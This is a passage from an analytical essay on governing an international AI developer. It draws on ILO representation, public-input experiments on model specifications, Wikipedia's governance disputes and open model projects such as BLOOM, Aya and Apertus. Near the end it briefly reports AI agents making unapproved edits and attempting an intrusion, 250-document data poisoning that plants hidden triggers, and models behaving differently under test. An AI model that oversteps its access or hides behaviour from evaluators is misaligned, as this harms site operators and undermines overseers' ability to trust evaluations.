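Eight states cooperate on the region's affairs through the Arctic Council, and six Indigenous organisations take part in its discussions. One represents the Sámi of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, so a people divided among four states has a single delegation. The states must consult these organisations, but only the states make decisions. The UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, which is also advisory, has 16 members, half nominated by governments and half by Indigenous organisations.

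The hardest question is who belongs to a people and who may choose its representatives. In 2015 Finland's highest administrative court ordered the country's Sámi Parliament to add to its electoral roll 93 people it had rejected. A UN human rights committee later found that Finland had violated Sámi rights. A government that could decide who belonged to a group might soon control the group's seat. A government could also fund a friendly organisation and present it as the group's voice. Elected bodies such as the Sámi parliaments are the safest choice where they exist, but many peoples have none.

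There are also thousands of Indigenous peoples, so most would have to share a seat with others from their region. Even 20 reserved seats in an assembly of 800 would rarely change the result of a vote. A right of consent over a narrow subject could be worth more. For example, a developer could promise not to train on a community's recordings without its agreement. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, refused to give its recordings of Māori speech to technology companies and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. Language communities, which run their own editions of Wikipedia, might hold this right even without a seat.

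### Governments, employers and workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives votes to people outside government. Each of its 187 member states sends four voting delegates to a yearly conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. They vote separately, so a country's worker delegate can oppose its government. Governments nominate the employer and worker delegates, but must do so in agreement with the country's most representative organisations.

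The ILO's conference adopts labour conventions by two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 748 delegates voted, a convention would need 499 votes. Governments have 374, so they would need at least 125 employer or worker delegates to join them. Unlike the Global Fund, the ILO counts all votes together, so employers cannot block a convention alone. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, which leaves enforcement with governments.

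Where the state controls the only trade union, a worker delegate who is independent on paper is in effect another representative of the government. The United States left the ILO in 1977, partly over this problem, and rejoined in 1980. Union delegates may also fail to represent informal workers, who make up more than half of the world's workforce and rarely belong to a union.

In Völkerrechtsblog, Huang proposes an advisory council for a world AI body that would give affected communities, AI companies and governments an equal voice. Huang describes the International Labour Organization (ILO) as giving each of its three groups one vote, but governments hold two of each country's four votes. The proposed council would suit a regulator better than a developer, because the companies on a developer's council would be its competitors. Workers, patients and teachers would be better candidates for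 those seats. Most countries have trade unions, patients' groups and teachers' associations that could nominate delegates, but AI users in general have no comparable organisations.

Whoever sets up such a body can also leave a group out. Stokel-Walker reports that a UN commission on AI launched in July 2026 has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but none from civil society or universities. Critics objected in an open letter. An AI developer's charter should therefore name the groups that have seats.

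### Asking people how a model should behave

AI companies have experimented with public input since 2023. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. Anthropic then trained a model on the statements that people with different outlooks supported. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the result, Collective Constitutional AI, was less biased in some areas than a model trained on the company's own principles. This was encouraging, but the participants came from one country. Landemore also notes that a small internal team, with some advice from outside experts and the model itself, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

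Meta has gathered opinions through group discussion. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries talked in small online groups about harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 and 2024, Meta held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. They discussed subjects such as cultural sensitivity and how long chatbots should keep data.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person considered five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI also had one of its models rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience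 and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is only an indirect measure of support for the Model Spec, because the participants never read it and another model might have interpreted it differently. Participants also had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's population.

The Collective Intelligence Project has since reached more countries through its Global Dialogues, holding six rounds in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*. It chose people from different groups and used AI to translate and guide the discussions. People in many cultures worried about fairness and misinformation, and wanted AI systems to explain their decisions and let people challenge them. Only 28% agreed that an AI should override rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome, but 58% thought AI could make better decisions on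 their behalf than their local elected representatives.

Ten thousand participants spread evenly over six rounds and 70 countries would be only about 24 people per country in each round. That is enough to find broad patterns but not to learn what Kenyans think, let alone what a minority in Kenya thinks. The organisation also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as partners and Google's charitable arm as a funder. It may well be independent in practice, but an international developer should pay for such studies from a fund that the developer's managers cannot cut.

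In 2025 Anthropic reached far more people through its own product, using an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it, in a single week. Landemore wants companies to run a much larger consultation on a constitution for AI, followed by live online discussions, then national assemblies and a global one. Landemore accepts that the first stage would not be representative, because it would mostly reach people who use AI. Some 2.2 billion people are still offline. The models that summarised the answers might also flatten moral differences. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed.

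Campaigners are also trying to bring citizens into the UN's talks on AI. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes a workshop, held with the Swiss foreign ministry and others, on lessons from a similar effort at the 2025 climate conference. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), proposes fixed points in the UN's work at which officials would have to consider what community assemblies had concluded. This addresses the weakness that Curato and colleagues found in 2021, when nobody at the climate conference had to respond to the assembly. By September the campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, was still designing a toolkit for the community assemblies, so it had no results on what they wanted.

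### From opinions to a model specification

Public opinion has to become written rules before it can affect training, and OpenAI tried two ways of writing them. In the first, a model looked for patterns in how people disagreed with the Model Spec, proposed changes to it, and tested whether the changes brought it closer to people's rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automatic method missed, such as what people wanted when a user hinted at suicide, but could not read answers from millions of people.

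OpenAI's staff then adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as large-scale political manipulation. Those risks are a reasonable ground for rejecting a popular proposal. But the participants had no vote on the final wording and no way to appeal, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the proposals with them.

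An international developer could give the public a more definite role:

1. People in every member country judge difficult cases in their own languages, with extra participants from the groups that a case affects most.
2. Staff draft changes to the specification and publish them along with the responses.
3. A citizens' assembly questions the staff, amends the draft and votes on it.
4. Member governments accept or reject the result by a fixed date and publish their reasons. If they miss the date, the change takes effect.
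5. Staff train the model, and outside testers check whether it follows the new text.

The fourth step would give citizens real influence without letting them commit governments' money. For the fifth step, the Collective Intelligence Project already helps local experts write tests. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, it worked with civil society groups there to ask models practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, unhelpful answers, often even when the testers had supplied local details. Tests like these can reveal failures that general principles would not have predicted.

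### What averaging leaves out

Turning many opinions into one rule usually means averaging them, which can leave out a minority's main concern. Suppose 17 people rate possible rules from −10 to 10. Two of them give one rule a 10 because it matters greatly to their community, and the other 15 give it 0. Its average is about 1.2, so it would lose to a rule that all 17 mildly like and rate 2.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with data from OpenAI's study. The researchers collected about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests, then made a shorter list with at most four compatible criteria per request. According to the paper, the short list often reflects the dominant views among the participants. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, and others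 wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short list includes a criterion about gender equality but none about Islam, although most people in Senegal are Muslim.

In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria only slightly more than 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons, so the criteria predicted the average opinion better than they predicted individual preferences.

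Collective Constitutional AI required statements to have support across opinion groups. This stopped a majority from imposing its view, but it also excluded statements the groups disagreed about, such as one about putting the needs of marginalised communities first and another about putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The model still has to answer questions on these subjects, so the company's other training determines what it says.

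Some disagreements have no middle position that would satisfy both sides. In another CoVal example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the short list of criteria, the model should stay neutral and also affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would not consider that affirmation neutral, while many gay people would be hurt by an answer that treated the legitimacy of their relationships as an open question.

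OpenAI suggests that future models could have several sets of defaults for people with different values. This would help with tone and many religious questions. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones et al., 2023) found wide agreement on global priorities for AI but almost none on how far AI should vary between regions and cultures, so people may not agree on when to use separate defaults either. If each country had its own defaults, its government would probably choose them, and a gay teenager in a country that punishes homosexuality would get the government's answer. Letting users choose among the defaults, within limits that protect other people, would be safer. Members would still have to vote on those limits, and some would be outvoted.

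## Wikipedia as a model: governance by contributors

People who want AI to belong to everyone often suggest running it like Wikipedia, because the encyclopedia is free and exists in more than 340 languages. The people who write Wikipedia's articles also write most of its rules, a charity runs the servers, and no government has a vote. Its volunteers have spent 25 years agreeing on how to describe religions, disputed borders and living politicians. An AI developer's members would face much the same task when they wrote a model specification.

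### Volunteers and the Foundation

Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own community, articles and rules. Anyone can change most pages, and people who do are called editors. Editors settle disagreements by consensus, which means arguing until one version has broad support grounded in the edition's policies, rather than simply counting votes. The most important policies require articles to be neutral and to rely on published sources.

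Editors choose administrators from among themselves. Administrators can delete pages, lock them and block people who misbehave, but their views on what an article should say count no more than anyone else's. Some larger editions also have an arbitration committee for disputes that nothing else has resolved. English Wikipedia's editors elect theirs by online ballot, and were filling nine seats in late 2025 (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025, *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*). The rules also apply to founders. In July 2026 The Signpost (2026), the English edition's volunteer newspaper, reported that the community had banned Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's two founders, for canvassing, which means recruiting supporters to sway a discussion.

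Wikipedia's language editions can set different rules on the same issue. English Wikipedia forbids editors from using AI to create or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions such as translations that a person has checked. Russian Wikipedia's guidance only urges caution, manual checking and disclosure, according to *AI and the Future of Wikimedia* (2026), an essay on Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog.

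Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, set up the Wikimedia Foundation, an American charity, in 2003. It owns the servers and trademarks, employs engineers and lawyers, and collects donations, but it does not write articles. Bri, Bluerasberry and Kolbe (2024) explained in *Wikimedia community votes to ratify Movement Charter; Wikimedia Foundation opposes ratification* that editors were due to choose four of the foundation's 12 trustees in 2024. Two more seats came up for election in 2025. The board has the final say even on the trustees editors choose. In December 2015 it dismissed James Heilman, a doctor whom editors had elected that summer, and editors elected him again in 2017.

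The Foundation and the volunteers can seriously harm each other. The Foundation can shut down a project, as it did in 2026 with Wikinews, a volunteer news site, and the volunteers can stop work. In 2019 the Foundation banned an English Wikipedia administrator for a year without publishing its evidence. About 20 other administrators resigned, the Foundation let the arbitration committee review the case, and the committee lifted the ban. In 2025 the Foundation paused a trial of AI-written article summaries because editors objected strongly.

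### One disputed edit

On 22 August 2013 Chelsea Manning, an American soldier whom a military court had just sentenced for leaking secret files, announced that she was a woman and asked people to use her new name. That day an editor renamed English Wikipedia's article about her, which had been titled "Bradley Manning". Others objected, and an administrator used special powers to keep the new title in place.

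Every article has a talk page where editors discuss its contents. The objectors used it to request a formal discussion about restoring the old title, and hundreds of editors joined over about a week. Supporters of "Chelsea" cited a guideline on respecting how people identify themselves, while supporters of "Bradley" cited the policy that a title should be the name most common in published sources. Three administrators then read the discussion and found no consensus. They restored the old title because the last stable version is the default when editors cannot agree.

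The panel allowed a new discussion a month later. By then many news organisations had switched to "Chelsea", and editors collected examples. In early October another panel found a consensus for "Chelsea Manning", and the article has kept that title.

The arbitration committee ruled about a week later, but not on the title, because it judges only how people behave. It barred several editors on both sides from working on transgender subjects and reprimanded the administrator who had used special powers. Nobody at Wikipedia has the job of making the final decision on what an article should say.

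A developer could copy much of this for its model specification by holding arguments in public, keeping the old text by default, and having a separate body handle misconduct. The process took about seven weeks, which is tolerable for a change of wording. A bigger problem is that Wikipedia's editors could look to outside sources for an answer, and changed the title after newspapers had made the same change, but no newspaper can settle how frankly a model should answer a teenager's question about sex. Wikipedia can also leave many disagreements open by reporting what each side believes. A model can do the same when someone asks what Catholics and Muslims teach, but not when it must either help with a request or refuse.

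### The Movement Charter

Consensus works within one edition, but questions that affect all editions, such as how to spend the donations, mostly go to the Foundation. People in the movement have suggested a global council for about 20 years, and a strategy process that began in 2018 recommended a charter. The charter was to divide power between the Foundation, individual editors and the affiliates, which are national chapters and other organised groups that the Foundation recognises.

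A committee of 15 people started drafting in November 2021 and published its final text in June 2024. The main new feature was a Global Council of 25 members, which could grow to 100 if all sides agreed, including the Foundation's board. The council would have dealt with technology, the distribution of money, and support for the movement's organisations.

In its own account of the process, the Movement Charter Drafting Committee (2024) reported that editors wanted firm rights and little bureaucracy, affiliates wanted to decentralise power, and the board wanted small, concrete changes. These groups never agreed on what the Council was for, so the committee had to choose the Council's size and structure without knowing its purpose. The committee also worked with the Foundation's lawyers to avoid constraining the board's legal duties, which left little room for a Council that could overrule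 the board.

Critics found many gaps in the draft. One editor, Joe Mabel, complained that it gave no length for members' terms and no clear way to remove a member, according to The Signpost (2024). The affiliates also disagreed with each other. Wikimedia Canada urged a yes vote, partly because large organisations such as Oxfam and the UN have charters. Wikimedia Australia abstained and suggested that the movement ratify the principles separately.

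The charter needed the approval of individual editors, affiliates and the board, each voting separately. An editor called The Land (2024) quoted the official results on the movement's mailing list:

| Group | Yes | No | Neutral | Share in favour, leaving out neutral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual editors | 1,710 | 623 | 113 | 73.3% |
| Affiliates | 93 | 18 | 18 | 83.8% |

About 70% of the editors who voted and 72% of the affiliates supported the charter, even with neutral votes counted as opposition. It failed because the board had refused to ratify it.

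The board voted on 8 July, a day before the polls closed, so it did not know the results. Its chair at the time, Tymkiv (2024), explained the board's reasons in a letter, *Wikimedia Foundation Board resolution and vote on the proposed Movement Charter*. Tymkiv wrote that the internet had changed a great deal since 2018 because of generative AI, new regulation and other threats, and that the movement's income was growing more slowly. The board preferred limited experiments to adopting the whole charter. Another trustee, Victoria Doronina, called the draft a "power grab by the affiliates" and pointed out that the quorum for individual editors was only 2% of those eligible.

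The complaint about turnout is fair, since 2,451 people are a tiny part of Wikipedia's community. The affiliates are harder to blame, because individual editors approved the charter by nearly three to one, although Doronina suspected some of them belonged to affiliates. In any case, the board was judging a proposal to share its own power and could block it alone. ICANN's board accepted the Empowered Community while it still needed the US government to hand over its role, but nobody had similar leverage over the Wikimedia Foundation. Founders of an AI developer would do better to divide power in the original charter, before anyone has money or servers to protect.

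### After the refusal

The board replaced the Council with three pilots. A technology council has met since October 2024 and advises the Foundation's engineers. A grants committee began a two-year trial in August 2025. It can set policy for the main grant fund and oversee the regional committees that award the money, but it only advises on the total amount, according to an update from the Wikimedia Foundation (2025). Grants came to $31.1 million in the year to June 2026, about 14% of the Foundation's spending, so even with complete control over grants, the committee would not control most of the budget.

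In July 2026, the committee published a draft strategy that aims to remove barriers for underrepresented communities (Diff, *Draft Grantmaking Strategy launched for consultation by the GRDC*, 2026). In the third pilot, the Foundation drafted new rules for recognising and funding affiliates and planned to put them to the board in September (Diff, *A Proposal for Updating the Wikimedia Movement Recognition and Funding Model*, 2026).

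The Wikimedia Foundation has gone further in delegating decisions on small grants. Diff's *A season of subsidiarity* (2026) describes how it transferred them to groups such as Wikimedia Colombia. In Nigeria, a national committee now scores applications and makes decisions without the Foundation's regional officer, while another African programme only makes recommendations to the Foundation, which decides. An AI developer could use the Nigerian model to award grants for language data at little risk.

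Elections to the board have gone less well. In 2025 the board removed two of the six shortlisted candidates before editors could vote, after press reports about one of them (The Signpost, 2025). The chair wrote that the Foundation needed a strongly unified board. The Wikipedian's *October Surprise*, a commentary on the affair, describes the board's dilemma. If it published damaging information about a candidate, people would accuse it of interfering, but if it kept quiet, they would stop trusting the election.

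Published rules for candidates are the obvious solution, and the board proposed some in July 2026. Candidates would have needed fluent English and two years' experience in a senior role, such as arbitrator, chair of a staffed affiliate, or board member of an organisation at least a tenth of the Foundation's size. Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* that ordinary editors could no longer have stood. By October the board had dropped this approach and was asking for opinions on two other options for 2027 (Diff's *Wikimedia Foundation Bulletin 2026 Issue 19* (2026)). So editors can still make the board withdraw a proposal, but they have no right to a particular result.

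### Accuracy and coverage

In 2005, the journal *Nature* ran the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy, asking experts to review 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found about four mistakes per Wikipedia article and three per *Britannica* article, with four serious errors in total for each encyclopedia. *Britannica* disputed the method. The result was impressive for a four-year-old site, but the test covered only science articles in English, where volunteers with expert knowledge are easiest to find.

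Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics and found that Wikipedia's were more biased than *Britannica*'s, on average in favour of the Democrats. The gap narrowed the more editors revised an article. A 2019 study by Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found that politically mixed groups of editors produced better articles than groups that leaned one way. The last two findings are encouraging for a developer that wants people who disagree to write a specification together. But editors choose the articles they work on, and delegates might not be as patient.

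Wikipedia's editors are not representative of the world's population. Researchers at Oxford reported in 2015 that five rich countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Italy) made 45% of all edits, and that the Netherlands had more editors than all of Africa. Surveys have repeatedly found that about 80% or more of editors are men. On French Wikipedia, women's share of biographies rose from 14% in 2016 to 20% in 2024, according to Diff's *Wikipédia à l'heure des innovations numériques* (2026). Some of the remaining gap comes from history and from what publishers have printed, but volunteers' choices also matter, since campaigns to write about women have raised the share.

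Wikipedia's coverage in a language depends on how many of its speakers have free time, internet access and published sources to cite. Hindi has several times as many speakers as German, yet German Wikipedia has about three million articles and Hindi Wikipedia fewer than 200,000. Article counts can also be misleading. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has about six million articles, but a Swedish programmer's bot wrote almost all of them from databases. In 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written tens of thousands of pages in the Scots edition. Few Scots speakers had been checking the pages. A developer that trained its model on such pages would teach it bad Scots, and one that relied on volunteers to check the model would have the same shortage of Scots speakers.

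### Entrenched elites and the Croatian edition

About 1% of English Wikipedia's editors wrote 77% of its text in the first ten years, according to researchers at Purdue University. Unequal effort becomes a problem when the most active people control the rules, but it does not by itself make a community undemocratic.

Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill looked for this in 683 wikis on the commercial host Wikia. As a wiki's community grew, it became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing ones undid more of experienced contributors' work. None of these wikis was a Wikipedia, and many covered games or television series, so they had fewer formal safeguards. But Aaron Halfaker and colleagues found a related problem on English Wikipedia. The number of active editors fell after 2007, largely because veterans using semi-automatic tools were rejecting newcomers' good-faith edits,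 while the rules had become too hard for newcomers to change.

In the Croatian edition, a small group of far-right administrators went much further. They controlled the site from about 2011 to 2020, blocked editors who disagreed and played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist regime that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. In 2013, Croatia's education minister publicly told students not to rely on the site. Volunteers from other editions discussed the problem for years but hesitated to override a self-governing community, and most of them could not read Croatian. The group lost control in 2020, and the Foundation published a critical report the next year.

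Serbian Wikipedia was about as old and as large as Croatian Wikipedia, and nationalists were interested in it too, but they never captured it. Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Hill interviewed people from both communities to find out why. They concluded that Croatian Wikipedia was a valuable target, had been slow to open its administration to new people, and ran more on personal loyalties than on formal rules. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the study covered only two cases and relied on interviews after the event.

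An AI developer that let each language community write its own part of the model specification would run the same risk. It would need fixed terms for the people in charge, a way to appeal to outside reviewers who can read the language, and a rule for when those reviewers step in. Waiting ten years to intervene would be far too long for a model that schools and ministries use every day.

### Languages instead of countries

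Wikipedia represents people who edit, grouped by language. Brazilians and Portuguese share an edition, while Indians are spread over more than 20. The stateless Kurds have separate editions in two of their main dialects. This is an advantage over any scheme of national votes. But people who read Wikipedia and never edit it have no say in how it is run.

The movement has tried adding regional seats to this system. The committee that enforces its code of conduct has 16 seats, some for regions and some open to anybody, and no more than two members may come from the same edition. The first election, in 2024, filled only seven seats, one short of a quorum. By the special election that followed, the English edition already had its two members, so the seat for the United States and Canada was closed to anyone whose home edition was English Wikipedia, as Bri and colleagues noted. Quotas that look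 sensible individually can together exclude nearly everyone, so a developer with seats for countries, languages and professions should test them together before adopting them.

Governments have no formal power in this system, but they can try threats. In the period covered by its latest transparency report, the Foundation received 953 requests from governments, companies and individuals to change or remove content and, according to Diff, granted two. A developer that answered to governments would find it much harder to refuse their requests.

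### Readers, money and AI companies

The Wikimedia Foundation estimated that human page views on Wikipedia were about 8% lower between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024. The decline has continued, but Diff's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) gives no newer percentage because many bots now pass as people. The Foundation improved its bot detection in 2025 and again in June 2026, but it cannot apply the latest method to older data because it deletes detailed logs after 90 days to protect privacy.

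AI is one of the causes. Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* describes a working paper by two University of Washington researchers on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Google turned them on by default in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France during the study. The researchers compared the same articles in English, German and French, and estimated that the summaries had cut visits from search engines to the English edition by about 5%. An earlier version of the paper, which used page views, estimated a 15% drop. Wikipedia can survive a 5% loss, but its future editors and donors come from its readers.

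The Wikimedia Foundation is not yet short of money. Diff's *Highlights from the Wikimedia Foundation and Wikimedia Endowment audit reports* (2026) reports revenue of $245.5 million in the year to June 2026, up 18%, and expenses of $216.6 million. The Foundation's reserves would last more than 16 months. Its appeal for donations in Britain annoyed people who learned about these reserves, according to International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026). Given the UN's difficulties with late payers, though, a large reserve seems sensible.

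AI companies depend on Wikipedia's text and pay little for it. The text is free to reuse, so the Wikimedia Foundation sells fast, reliable access to it. This service earned $13.1 million from 16 paying customers, or 5.3% of the Foundation's revenue, according to Diff's *Wikimedia Enterprise Financial Report* (2026). Its customers include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. The Foundation caps such income at 30% of its revenue so that small donors provide most of the money. An AI developer's charter could include a similar cap, which WAICO's Agreement lacks.

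Other companies take the text without paying, and the Foundation blocks or slows billions of automated requests a day. In autumn 2026 it reported that "rogue" AI agents, which it believes OpenAI operated, had made unapproved test edits and had tried and failed to break into a note-taking tool. The agents had also sent millions of requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Foundation found no sign that they had compromised its systems. It has filed a brief in a major copyright case involving OpenAI and Microsoft, with the stated aim of protecting open knowledge (Diff's *Wikimedia Foundation Bulletin 2026 Issue 21* (2026)).

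### Could an AI developer work this way?

Wikipedia's methods suit an encyclopedia for reasons that may not apply to AI. Useful points to compare are how easily contributors can split up the work, how much capital they need, whether they can reverse mistakes, whether outsiders can judge the quality, and whether people who disagree can leave with a copy of the work.

A Wikipedia editor can correct a date in the article on Lake Victoria without consulting the editors of unrelated articles. Contributors can't divide up a model by subject in the same way, because training spreads information about each subject across the model's weights. They could more easily divide the work around the training run, such as collecting and checking text in their own languages, writing test questions, and suggesting examples for the model specification. But a central team would still have to decide how much of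 each language to include in the training data, and that decision could matter more than thousands of contributions.

An AI developer differs from Wikipedia most in how much capital it needs. Wikipedia's most valuable input is its editors' unpaid time. The Foundation spent $100 million on technology and product development in its last financial year, while the European blueprint for a joint AI laboratory allows about €25 billion for data centres alone. This difference also affects who has power. Wikipedia's editors can win arguments with the Foundation because the site would decay without them. If volunteers walked out of an AI developer, it would lose some good data and tests, but whoever paid for the chips could carry on. Contributors would therefore need rights in the charter to replace the bargaining power that editors get from their work.

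Wikipedia can let almost anyone edit because it keeps every old version of a page, and an editor can restore one in seconds. This fails when nobody notices an error, as in 2005, when a false biography linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed online for four months. An AI developer could treat its specification like a wiki page, with a public history and easy reversals, since a draft has no effect until somebody trains a model on it. It could also replace a model on its own servers with the previous one. Opening up training data is more dangerous. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in every model they tested, whatever its size. Finding and removing such a trigger is much harder than undoing an edit, and nobody can undo the release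 of weights.

Readers who doubt a sentence in Wikipedia don't have to trust its author, because they can follow the footnote and see who wrote the sentence and when. A reader can learn nothing from a model's weights, and even specialists can explain only part of what the weights do. Outsiders can instead test the model's answers, as the civic groups in Sri Lanka did before the local elections, which requires local knowledge more than mathematics. But tests cover only the questions that somebody thought to ask, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A developer could make its model easier to check by publishing its training data where the law allows and giving independent testers the same access as its own staff.

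Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy the whole encyclopedia and start a rival, called a fork. In 2002 most of the Spanish edition's contributors left to found their own encyclopedia because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. In response, Wikipedia promised not to, and it still has no advertisements. The Spanish edition eventually outgrew the fork.

Governments can also benefit from copying. Ruwiki, which opened to the public in 2023, copied the articles of Russian Wikipedia and altered some of them to comply with Russian law. The Signpost (2025) covered a study that compared 1.9 million articles in the two encyclopedias and grouped the changes by subject to trace how the fork manipulated knowledge. The original Russian edition still exists, so readers who can reach it can compare the two.

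If an AI developer released its model weights, members who disagreed with it could leave and take the latest model with them. They could not train the next one without their own chips, so within a year or two their copy would be well behind the frontier. Members could threaten to leave more convincingly if the charter also entitled them to the training code, the data and some of the computing time they had paid for. Those rights would help members that objected to censorship, but also members that wanted to remove the safeguards.

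## AI models built by open collaborations

Researchers have tried to build AI models roughly the way volunteers build Wikipedia, with people in many countries contributing text, tests and expertise. Thousands of people joined the two best-known early projects, but each depended on one country or company for its computers. Newer projects are trying to spread out the training as well.

### BLOOM and Aya

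More than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries took part in BigScience, a year-long project that produced the language model BLOOM in July 2022. The company Hugging Face coordinated their work. About 30 working groups selected text, designed the model, wrote tests and studied legal questions. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages.

French public research agencies provided the computing time, worth about €3 million, on a state-owned supercomputer near Paris. A small engineering team ran the training there for nearly four months. The organisers and the heads of the working groups made the final decisions, but the French grant limited the model's size. Volunteers had more influence over the data, although they could find little text in some languages. The Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba, supplied about 0.03% of the total.

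BLOOM was soon outdated. It was trained on about 366 billion tokens (words and word fragments). In March 2022, the month its training began, DeepMind researchers published evidence that a model should be trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which for BLOOM would have meant 3.5 trillion. Companies had also trained their models on too little data, so collaboration did not cause the mistake. But the companies could pay to try again the next year, while BigScience was a single project with a single grant.

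The non-profit research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere built Aya, a model that works in 101 languages, with about 3,000 contributors in 119 countries. Fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote or corrected some 204,000 examples of requests and good answers. Cohere's researchers combined these with much larger translated collections and used them to fine-tune an existing Google model. Training this model a little further avoided the cost of a large training run. Cohere released Aya in February 2024.

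Cohere funded Aya and decided what to release. It built the next Aya models on its own commercial technology, cut the number of languages to 23 and chose a licence that bars commercial use. Concentrating on fewer languages may well have made those models better, but Aya's volunteers had no vote on the change.

### Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus is a national project that anyone can copy. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists the team behind the first version, most of whom came from two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which owns the computer used for training. The larger of the two models has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The team publishes its training data and code along with the weights, so outsiders can check what went into the model.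 Most companies that release weights keep the data secret.

Version 1.5 came out in July 2026 and can also process images and sound. Its technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), credits a grant from CSCS, with smaller sums from the Swiss National Science Foundation and from groups that promote Romansh, a language with around 60,000 speakers in the Alps.

Romansh provides some of the best evidence that a small community can improve a large model. When bilingual people scored translations from German into one Romansh dialect, the model's new version got 77.1 points out of 100, compared with 51.8 for the first. Lia Rumantscha, the language's umbrella organisation, attributes the improvement to its work with the University of Zurich, which supplied training material and research from a translation system they had already built. The speakers relied on someone else's supercomputer, so the work depended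 on its owners caring about Romansh.

People abroad have adapted Apertus without asking permission. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, made a version for Southeast Asian languages. Current AI, a public-interest fund founded at the 2025 Paris summit, built a chatbot on Apertus in seven weeks with open-source contributors, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times (Ibrahim, 2026, *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*), though one user can account for many downloads.

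The team is already training Apertus 2.0 on thousands of chips in Lugano and plans to release it in 2027, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure. He justifies the expense partly by noting that access to foreign models can end suddenly, as when Anthropic blocked Claude in June because of American export controls. Apertus's open weights also protect other countries from losing access. But Swiss institutions choose the data, the size and the release date, and governments such as Kenya's or Bangladesh's can only accept the result or modify it.

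### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry would let other countries take part in the training itself. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta started in 2023, launched it in April 2026. Partners would train a base model together, and each could then build a version for its own languages and laws.

The AI Alliance's main web page for *Project Tapestry* lists five partners so far, including BharatGen, an AI developer backed by the Indian government, and Monash University in Australia. The partners intend to start from an existing open-weight model, train a small one from scratch by the end of 2026, and attempt a frontier-scale model no earlier than summer 2027. That last stage depends on computing power, data and money that the project does not yet have.

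About 30 people planned the work in Paris in May 2026. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes four ways to contribute data:

- give it to everyone;
- let the consortium train on it but not pass it on;
- keep it on local computers and share only what the model learned from it;
- use it only in the partner's own version, which the consortium never sees.

These options are useful because a national archive, a hospital and a newspaper have different reasons for not handing over their files. An international developer could offer the same options whatever its voting system.

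The project's own governance is less developed. The AI Alliance announced at the launch that representatives of major contributing organisations would form a board. This structure is closer to Intelsat's than to the United Nations', because influence would depend on contributions, and the contributors include companies and universities as well as states. Countries that supply only data can expect "governance input", which could mean a vote or just a chance to comment.

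### How partners can train one model

The technical plan adapts a method that phone makers use to improve features such as predictive keyboards without collecting what people type. Tapestry would have dozens of large computing centres instead of millions of phones. Project Tapestry (2026) calls this "consortium training", and it works in a cycle:

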